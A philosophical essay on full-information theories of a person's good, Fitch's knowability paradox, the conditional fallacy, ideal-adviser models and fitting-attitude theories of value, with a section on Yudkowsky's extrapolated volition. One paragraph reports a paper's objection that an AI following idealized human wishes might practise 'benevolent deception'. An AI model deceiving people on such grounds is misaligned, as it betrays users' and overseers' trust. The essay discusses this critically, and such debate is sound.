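The weakest requirement is that the person know more than she does now. Fred needs to learn only which box contains the diamond, and nothing in the proof prevents this. But knowing more can't always mean keeping everything one already knows and adding to it. Ann may know that nobody will ever test the sauce. If she tested it and learned about the peanuts, she would know something new, but she could no longer know that nobody will ever test the sauce, because that would be false.

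A larger problem is that the answer can depend on how much information the person has. Suppose Ann learns that the satay is the best in the city, and wants it more. Then she learns that it contains peanuts, which she is allergic to, and doesn't want it at all. Then she learns that a pill in her bag would prevent the reaction, and wants it again. She knows more at each step, so a theory that appeals only to what she would want if she knew more doesn't tell us whether the satay is good for her.

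Railton hopes there is a definite answer about what a person would want with full information. He points out in a footnote that we are usually confident about what someone would want after a small change in belief, as with Lonnie and the milk. A long series of small changes might take us to the fully informed person, if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result. He calls this a big "if". The order could matter because someone who learns the solution to a detective novel before the plot may never come to care about the plot.

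Several theories do give a stopping point. Lewis's is the fullest possible acquaintance, which doesn't require an impossible state, though there may be no single fullest state if becoming acquainted with one life makes it harder to imagine another. Brandt's book stops at available information. No information about the peanuts was available to Ann, so her desire for the satay can be rational even though eating it might kill her. Don Loeb similarly objected that stopping at the science of a person's own day makes that person's good implausibly relative. Smoking could then be good for someone in 1850 and bad for an exactly similar person in 1990, only because doctors had learned more.

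Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal has no fixed stopping point. He describes three things that can make an extrapolation less trustworthy:

| Term | What it measures | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | how far the wish contradicts itself | you would reject a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't |
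| Distance | how hard it would be to explain the wish to you now | Fred as a hunter-gatherer, deciding how to program an AI |

At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as somebody explained the wish to him. At a medium distance, he would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance, he couldn't understand the wish. Yudkowsky suggests that distance should weaken positive instructions faster than warnings. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, an AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

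Someone still has to decide how much distance is too much. Yudkowsky proposes that the programmers choose only a starting procedure, which can then replace itself with whatever procedure people would prefer after extrapolation. He admits that different starting procedures might lead to different results, each acceptable by its own standards. His later version limits the extrapolation to what the AI knows, so the result depends on which AI is used.

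Recent work on AI has mostly objected to other parts of the proposal. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) describes humanity's extrapolated volition as "idealized but in practice unknowable", and questions why it should take precedence over the messy preferences that people express. "In practice unknowable" means that nobody could work out what the extrapolated volition is. This is unrelated to Fitch's proof, because a question about a possible situation can still be too hard to answer.

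*Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should support human flourishing, doesn't assume that extrapolating people's values would lead to one coherent result. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that "if we knew more" already presupposes accuracy. A process that filled someone with false beliefs would not show what they would want if they knew more. People can check the accuracy of an AI's claims today, but not the wish that extrapolation would finally produce. The paper also objects that nothing limits what that wish might be. If idealized humans would approve of some benevolent deception, an AI that followed their wish would deceive us.

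### Lives that nobody could compare

In the 1990s David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb argued that full-information theories fail for a different reason: no one person could take in all the relevant experiences. Suppose Ann is deciding whether to become a nun or a trader. To be fully informed, it seems, she must know what each life would be like for her.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of his argument by the writer Gwern on the forum LessWrong, sets out the options that Sobel considers:

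1. Ann doesn't live the lives she is judging. Then she lacks whatever can be learned only by living them.
2. She lives them one after another and remembers them all. Then the later lives aren't the ones she was supposed to judge. A nun who remembers twenty years on a trading floor doesn't have the experience of a nun who has never left her village.
3. She forgets each life before she starts the next. Then each life is as it should be, but she may judge the lives differently at different times, and we need some way to decide which judgment counts.

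Rosati's argument is about character more than memory. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, contrasts choosing a life with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating licorice rather than peach doesn't change your tastes. But a life of sympathetic attention to others develops sensibilities that a life of determined obtuseness would destroy, and people normally have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life. Someone who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

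Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such a person is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also notes that Rosati's argument targets theories on which the person knows everything there is to know about her options. It doesn't affect a theory on which she knows everything she is capable of knowing.

Loeb's concerns are more practical. For instance, it could take many lifetimes to learn enough, and a person's judgments could keep changing as more information came in. Gwern answers that these are limits of human psychology, not physics, so a powerful enough mind might not have them. He also rejects Sobel's assumption that the informed person must never make a mistake. In two other replies that Gwern reports, Stephen Campbell suggests that the informed person could compare lives in pairs and accept a rough ranking, as we do with flavours of ice cream, and Anton Tupa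 thinks that she could judge a life well without living it. A reader of Gwern's post suggested that if equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, perhaps neither life is better for that person.

Unlike the logical objection, these objections depend on what minds are like. Ann's inability to know every actual truth doesn't come from any weakness in her memory or imagination, so an unlimited mind would have the same problem, but perhaps a very unusual mind could appreciate both lives. The logical objection also needs only one unknown truth, however trivial, and a theorist can avoid it by leaving trivial truths out or by describing the required knowledge more carefully. Neither change answers Sobel, because what the two lives would be like is as relevant to Ann's choice as anything could be, and she may not learn it even if she knows every fact about both lives as a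 fact about the actual situation. Lewis's theory is the most vulnerable to these objections because it directly requires imaginative acquaintance.

Sobel's second option has something in common with Fitch's proof. Part of the sheltered nun's experience is having known nothing else. Ann can't have that experience while she remembers the trading floor, just as she can't know that the satay contains peanuts if nobody ever knows it. But people can know about their own past ignorance, and logic doesn't prevent Ann from living the nun's life first and remembering it later. Whether she could still know from memory what innocence was like seems to depend on how good memories are.

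### A creator whom nobody knows about

Some truths about religion could be both important to how people should live and impossible for them to know. Consider the statement "There is a creator, and nobody ever knows that there is." If the creator knows that it created the world, then somebody does know, and the statement is false. So the interesting version is about humans:

- There is a creator, and no human ever knows that there is.

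If this is true, no human could know it. The creator could, just as Bob can know what Ann never finds out. The first half may be knowable to humans as well, since a creator could presumably reveal itself even if it never does. Atheists have a matching statement:

- There is no creator, and no human ever knows that there isn't.

If no human ever settles the question, one of these statements is true, at least in classical logic, and no human could know which.

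Suppose that Ann thinks people should spend their lives in worship and Bob thinks they shouldn't, but both agree that worship would be right if there were a creator. They may argue forever because they lack evidence about whether there is a creator. If there is one, that fact may be knowable, even though the conjunction "there is a creator and no one knows it" is not. To say what Ann and Bob would want if they were informed, we need only ask what they would want if they knew that there was a creator, not what they would want if they knew the whole conjunction.

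It matters more if Ann and Bob disagree about how to live with a hidden creator. Perhaps Ann thinks that a creator who never lets anyone know it exists wants people to live as though they were alone, while Bob thinks the best response to such a creator is trust without knowledge. We can't settle this by asking what they would want if they knew there was a creator no human ever knows about. If a voice from the sky told them, the creator would no longer be hidden from them, and Bob could no longer trust without knowledge. They might agree about how to live with a creator who speaks to them and still disagree about how to live with one who stays hidden.

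Informed versions of Ann and Bob in another situation could know that there is a creator in *our* situation and that no human here ever knows it. They could then consider how they would want to live here. If they agreed, the actual disagreement would have a right answer according to a full-information theory. The actual Ann and Bob couldn't know that it was the right answer for them, because they couldn't know that they were in such a situation.

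Even then the two informed versions might not agree. Railton describes a familiar argument, which he associates with A. J. Ayer, that people with different ultimate values could keep them whatever the evidence without being irrational. If Ann and Bob differ in this way, their disagreement isn't due to any hidden truth, and learning more wouldn't end it.

As an example of a religious disagreement of this kind, Yudkowsky imagines members of al-Qaeda who are programming a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a mistake. He thinks they would advise an atheist programmer to include everyone in the extrapolation and to extend it far enough for everyone to see, as they expect, the light of Islam. He also says that if they could glimpse the result, he wouldn't want them to discover that everybody ends up an atheist. Each side can accept the procedure because each expects that knowing more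 would change the other side's mind. But if the AI doesn't know whether there is a creator, giving people everything it knows won't tell them who was right. Their wishes may then not converge, in which case Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave people's options open.

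## When being informed changes what is good for someone

Bob can trust a hidden creator without knowing it exists, but only as long as nobody tells him it does. Many ordinary goods also depend on somebody's ignorance. A theory that judges what is good for people by supposing they are informed can be wrong about these goods, even when the information is modest and possible to have.

### The conditional fallacy

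Philosophers often explain what a thing is actually like by what would happen in other circumstances. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, gives the general form of these explanations:

X is F ↔ (if X were in circumstances C, X would be G)

Suppose we define a thing as red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in good light. A definition like this commits the conditional fallacy if it does not account for the possibility that putting the thing in the specified circumstances would itself change whether it has the property. Suikkanen's first example is a shy chameleon that sits green on its leaf but blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. Because it would look red to observers, the definition makes it red even when it is unobserved and green.

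Robert Shope, who identified the fallacy, argued in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires* (1978) that John Rawls's and Richard Brandt's definitions of a rational desire fail mainly because they rely on "would". Brandt's definition can go wrong about curiosity, for example. Suppose Ann wants to know, for its own sake, how swallows find their way to Africa. Brandt's test is whether her desire would survive all the relevant information, which here includes how swallows navigate. It wouldn't, because once she knew that, she would have nothing left to be curious about. So her curiosity counts as irrational, although there is nothing wrong with it.

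Shope thinks Brandt should have looked at how much the facts influence a desire in the actual situation. Shope tries to define rational desires this way, without using the word "would", but runs into so many other problems that he concludes we can't yet define them.

Theories of what is good for a person have the same difficulty. Suppose a traveller is lost in Lisbon and passes a shop that sells guidebooks. A guidebook would be good for him, but if he knew everything, he would know the way to his hotel and wouldn't want a guidebook. Supposing that he knows less than everything doesn't help, since even a modest theory has to include facts like the way to the hotel. Like the warning about peanuts, the guidebook is useful because of a Fitch conjunction about one person: the hotel is behind the cathedral, and he doesn't know that it is.

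The traveller's ignorance is bad for him, and the guidebook helps by removing it, but some good things depend on ignorance. Ann would love the surprise party her friends are planning, but an informed Ann would know about it and couldn't be surprised. She also has an unread detective novel, and an informed Ann would already know who did it. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, discusses a similar case from David Sobel, a food with such a peculiar taste that people are glad to have tried it once but never want it again. Someone who knows the taste from experience doesn't want the food, but this is no reason for a newcomer not to try it.

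One general remedy, which Suikkanen attributes to Crispin Wright, is to apply the equation only when the circumstances C already hold. The definition of redness then covers only the chameleons that people are looking at. This remedy is no use for defining what is good for people, because hardly anyone is fully informed.

### Imitating an informed self and consulting one

A better remedy is to ask what the informed person would want for the uninformed one, as Railton did with Lonnie-Plus and as Michael Smith also proposes. The informed traveller has no use for a guidebook, but he would want his lost self to have one. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, calls this the advisor model, in which we consult our informed selves, and contrasts it with the exemplar model, in which we imitate them.

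The two models give different answers in many cases. Smith takes the squash player in the table below from Gary Watson. She is so angry about losing that if she went near her opponent, she would hit him with her racket. Sušnik's *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances* (2017) discusses the logic course, which is a standard example.

| The actual person | What the informed self would want for herself | What she would want for the actual person |
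|---|---|---|
| is lost in Lisbon | no guidebook | a guidebook |
| hasn't read the detective novel | a different novel | to read it without hearing the ending |
| is furious about losing at squash | to shake her opponent's hand | to leave the court and calm down |
| often makes mistakes in reasoning | no logic course | a logic course |

The right-hand column is much more sensible. The remedy works because the informed self, in one situation, judges a life that stays unchanged in another. As Suikkanen remarks, it can't help with colours, because there are no fully rational chameleons to advise the actual ones.

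Railton defines a person's good as what that person's informed self would want them to want or pursue. This suits the guidebook case, but Ann's informed self might want her to have a surprise party without wanting her to want one, since someone who hopes for a surprise party starts looking for signs of it. For such goods, the definition should refer only to what the informed self would want to happen.

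The adviser also has to keep quiet, because she would ruin the party if she told Ann to be home by seven on Friday because her friends would be hiding in the kitchen. Kate Manne proposed that someone has a reason to do something only if she would be motivated to do it after an ideal adviser, a flesh-and-blood human being, had reasoned with her. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, objects that the conversation can change the person's situation just as information can. He imagines an extreme introvert who is lonely after seeing nobody for a long time. She has an excellent reason to call an old friend who is in town. But any social contact exhausts her for weeks, so after talking to the adviser she would no longer want to call anyone.

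Manne answers such problems by choosing the conversation carefully. Suppose a man is about to drink what he thinks is gin but is really petrol, and he has a reason to find out what is in the glass. If the adviser tells him it is petrol, he has nothing left to find out. But if she says only that it isn't what he thinks, he will want to investigate. This works for the man, but it doesn't help the introvert, because even the shortest conversation exhausts her.

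Consulting idealized people also doesn't work when the theory needs people to agree on something. Nicholas Southwood's theory is that an act is wrong if we would agree to live by a code forbidding it if we were all perfectly rational in deliberating together. Suikkanen points out that such people would never settle disagreements by force, so they would have no use for a rule against it. We can't ask them to agree on how *we* should live, because nobody can make an agreement for someone else.

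They could agree on how they would live in our circumstances. But then the rules for our world, where most rich people give little to charity, would also determine how much they should give in their own world, where everyone does their share. Suikkanen thinks the amount would be wrong whichever rule they chose.

### What the adviser has to know

Ann's informed self knows how the detective novel ends. To advise Ann, she must also know that Ann doesn't. If e is the proposition that the butler did it, what she knows can't be this:

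Kₐe ∧ Kₐ¬Kₐe

She can, however, know the ending and know that Ann doesn't know it in the actual situation:

Kₐe ∧ Kₐ@¬Kₐe

This is the kind of knowledge about another situation that Edgington describes. Heylen points out that knowing one actual truth in this way may bring knowledge of all the others, but this is not a problem for an adviser. The theorist still has to explain how the adviser can think about the actual Ann rather than one of the countless possible Anns who haven't read the novel.

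The adviser's wish also raises a new problem. If she wants the traveller to *actually* have a guidebook, she wants something that is either true in every possible situation or false in every one. If he has no guidebook, she wants the impossible. It seems better to give her the conditional wish that she would have a guidebook if she were lost as he is. But "as he is" has to cover everything that matters. If it leaves out that he can't read Portuguese, she may wish for a guidebook he can't read.

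Often the adviser doesn't need to be in another situation. Tomorrow, Ann will have finished the novel and will know that she hadn't finished it today. Bob has read it and knows that Ann hasn't. Sušnik asks why the adviser has to be an ideal version of oneself when any well-informed person could give advice. One answer is that Bob may like different books, so he would have to know Ann's tastes and want things for her sake.

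Robertson also suggests that an adviser can recognize somebody's ignorance while sharing it. The traveller's friend can see that the traveller needs a guidebook without knowing the way to the hotel. This works well when the advice is to find something out, but less well when the right advice depends on a fact the adviser doesn't know, such as that the guidebook is out of date and its directions lead into the river.

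These substitutes all fail when what matters is that *nobody* ever knows something. Suppose a remote valley is unspoilt, nobody ever knows it is, and the animals there are better off if both facts stay true. No one in our situation, now or later, can take both facts into account. A theory that requires someone to do so has to rely on people in other situations.

### Advice that nobody could follow

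Smith uses his remedy in a theory of reasons, so it has to do more than give sensible answers. Following Bernard Williams, many philosophers hold that somebody has a reason to do something only if she could come to do it for that reason. Robert Johnson objected that consulting an adviser breaks this connection between having a reason and being able to act on it. The informed self's wish is that Ann should leave the squash court, not that she herself should leave it, so the wish doesn't motivate the informed self to do anything, and Ann may not know about it.

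According to Sušnik, Johnson gave the example in 1999 of a man who wakes up convinced that he is James Bond. His informed self would want him to see a doctor, but doesn't share the delusion and so has no reason to see one. The man himself can't go to get his delusion treated as long as he believes he is Bond. He might end up at the hospital on some imagined secret mission, but he wouldn't be following the advice.

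Sušnik replies that whether the man has a reason to see a doctor depends on whether he could come to doubt that he is Bond. He may still have many true beliefs about his past, and if someone pointed out that these don't fit with being Bond, he might work out that he was ill. In that case he has a reason to see a doctor, and he could act on it. Mark van Roojen similarly proposes a better self who is improved but not ideal. Sušnik concludes that if the man could never come to doubt that he is Bond, he has no reason to see a doctor.

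Tubert defends the adviser but reaches a similar result. Her adviser considers the person's basic desires and what he can recognize and respond to. The adviser wouldn't recommend something he couldn't do for the reason she has in mind, just as we wouldn't advise a friend who is late for work to fly there. This connects the advice to the man's own motives, as Johnson demanded. But if his delusion is complete, the adviser also can't advise him to see a doctor on the grounds that he is ill.

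This is hard to accept as an account of what is *good* for him. Treatment would surely do him good even if nothing could persuade him to seek it, which may be why we would take him to the hospital ourselves. So Johnson's objection counts more against theories of reasons than against Railton's theory of a person's good, which can allow that some things are good for us even though we cannot pursue them.

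Robertson's defence of Williams turns on a point of logic. Sobel had suggested that there may be reasons that a person can't both have and act on at the same time. Robertson replies that Williams requires something weaker:

- What Sobel's reasons rule out: ◊(she has the reason and acts on it)
- What Williams requires: she has the reason → ◊(she acts on it)

The second can be true when the first is false, because somebody might act on a reason in a situation where she no longer has it.

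Robertson gives a case that seems to count against Williams. Emma's brain makes her unable to reason soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes eternal agony in anyone who can already reason soundly about even one thing. Emma seems to have a reason to take the pill, but a version of her who reasoned soundly about whether to take it would rightly refuse. The case is no problem if Emma's reasons depend on what her informed self would want the actual Emma to do, since that self would want her to take the pill. Robertson leaves open whether Williams has an answer.

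### Truths that nobody could be happy about

Some theories link value to what people could want or enjoy, without requiring them to be informed. The unspoilt valley suggests testing these theories by asking whether a state of affairs could be good even though nobody could appreciate it, because it would not exist if anyone did.

Being happy about something is often factive, as knowledge is. Ann can be happy that it is sunny only if it is sunny. If it is raining, she is happy only because she *thinks* it is sunny. Salerno (2018), in *Knowability and a New Paradox of Happiness*, develops a version of Fitch's paradox for happiness and concludes that it is a paradox even for people who find the knowledge version harmless.

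The simplest way to build such a version is to replace "knows that" with "is happy that" throughout the Church–Fitch proof. But this isn't safe, because distribution fails for happiness. Somebody may be happy that she had an operation and survived it without being happy that she had an operation. Williamson's repair, which avoids distribution, still works. Let p be some dull truth about Caesar's hair, and consider this statement:

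- p, and nobody is ever happy about a conjunction that has p as a part.

Nobody could be happy that this statement is true, because their happiness would make its second half false, just as knowing Williamson's version would make its second half false.

An optimist might believe that every truth is one that somebody could be happy about. This belief implies that every truth is part of something that somebody, at some time, is actually happy about. It looks more modest than that, since a strange enough person could be happy about almost anything.

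Several responses to the paradox of knowability have no counterpart here. Berkeley's God knows every truth, but few believers would say that God is happy about every truth. Sander's intuitionist can say that whoever proves p thereby knows p, but people can prove things without being happy about them. An anti-realist can exempt unknowable truths from her principle, but the same exemption doesn't help the optimist, because a truth that nobody could be happy about may still be knowable. A historian could know that the number of Caesar's hairs was even and that nobody is ever happy about anything that includes this fact, as long as knowing it didn't please her. The optimist can still give up his principle, as Williamson would advise the anti-realist to do.

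The paradox matters for theories of value because there may be good situations that nobody could be happy about, just as there are truths that nobody could know. Suppose the valley is full of healthy animals and nobody is ever happy about anything that includes this fact. The whole situation still seems good, mostly because of the animals, but nobody could be happy that it obtains, because then it would not obtain. So any theory on which people could be happy about every good thing is false, unless its defenders deny that the whole situation is good.

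### Goods that nobody could favour

The best-known theory of this kind is the fitting-attitude theory, on which something is valuable if and only if it is fitting, or appropriate, to favour it. Favouring includes wanting something, pursuing it and taking pleasure in it. The philosopher Kent Hurtig combines the theory with the premise that an attitude can be fitting only if people can have it, much as many philosophers think that we ought to do something only if we can. The result resembles the knowability principle:

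x is valuable → ◊(somebody favours x)

Krister Bykvist had already tested the theory on a universe that contains happy egrets but never anyone who can favour anything. Such a universe seems good, but nobody could bring it about on purpose or be pleased that the universe is like this, because it would then contain someone who favoured something. One reply is that only the egrets' happiness is good in itself, and people can favour that. Bykvist answers that we also evaluate lives, outcomes and whole worlds, which mostly get their value from their parts, and that the theory would lose much of its appeal if it didn't cover them.

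Francesco Orsi has a better reply. We can imagine this universe and take pleasure in the thought of it without being in it. Favouring something, unlike knowing it, doesn't require it to be true. Suppose someone takes pleasure in imagining a valley that nobody ever favours. She may thereby favour the valley, which would make it false that nobody ever does. But there is no contradiction, because what she imagined didn't have to be true.

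Hurtig therefore looks for a case in our own universe. He chooses something bad, which should be fitting to disfavour according to the same theory.

1. There is an important truth, p, that nobody ever has any attitude towards. People never believe it, doubt it or even consider it.
2. It is bad that p is true and nobody ever has any attitude towards it, since it would be good for people to know p.
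3. Nobody in our situation can disfavour this, because she would need some attitude towards p.
4. Somebody in another situation could disfavour it only if she could single out our situation, since what is bad is that it is so *here*.
5. Nothing connects her to our situation, so it is unclear how she could single it out.

This is Williamson's objection to Edgington with "disfavours" in place of "knows". Hurtig claims only that the theory's defenders need to give an explanation, not that the objection refutes the theory. A hedonist, who thinks that to be good is to be pleasant, doesn't need to give one, because something can be pleasant whether or not anyone could favour it.

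A defender might deny step 2 by saying that it would be good for people to know p but isn't bad that they don't. Hurtig answers that their ignorance must then be neutral, and on this theory something is neutral if it is fitting to be indifferent to it. But indifference is also an attitude, so it requires someone who can think about p. Someone who has never heard of a film, for example, isn't indifferent to it. And if it would be *better* for people to know p, it must be fitting to prefer that they do, which also requires someone who can think about p.

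Step 4 is more doubtful. Somebody in another situation can think of p and imagine, with regret, a universe in which p is true and nobody ever thinks of it. She doesn't need to single out our universe, any more than we need to single out a particular universe of egrets. Hurtig insists that it is a further bad thing that this is so in the *actual* world, and that the theory must cover it even if its badness derives from something more general. But the defender can say that a certain kind of ignorance is bad and that our world contains it, without needing a separate attitude for the second fact. For an intensionalist, the second fact isn't even a candidate for being bad, because a true statement about what is "actually" so is a tautology, and it would be odd to regret a tautology.

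If this is right, a good thing that nobody ever favours is a counterexample only to theories that require people to know about it, or be happy that it is so, while nobody favours it. Lewis's theory requires only imaginative acquaintance, and people can imagine a valley that nobody ever appreciates.
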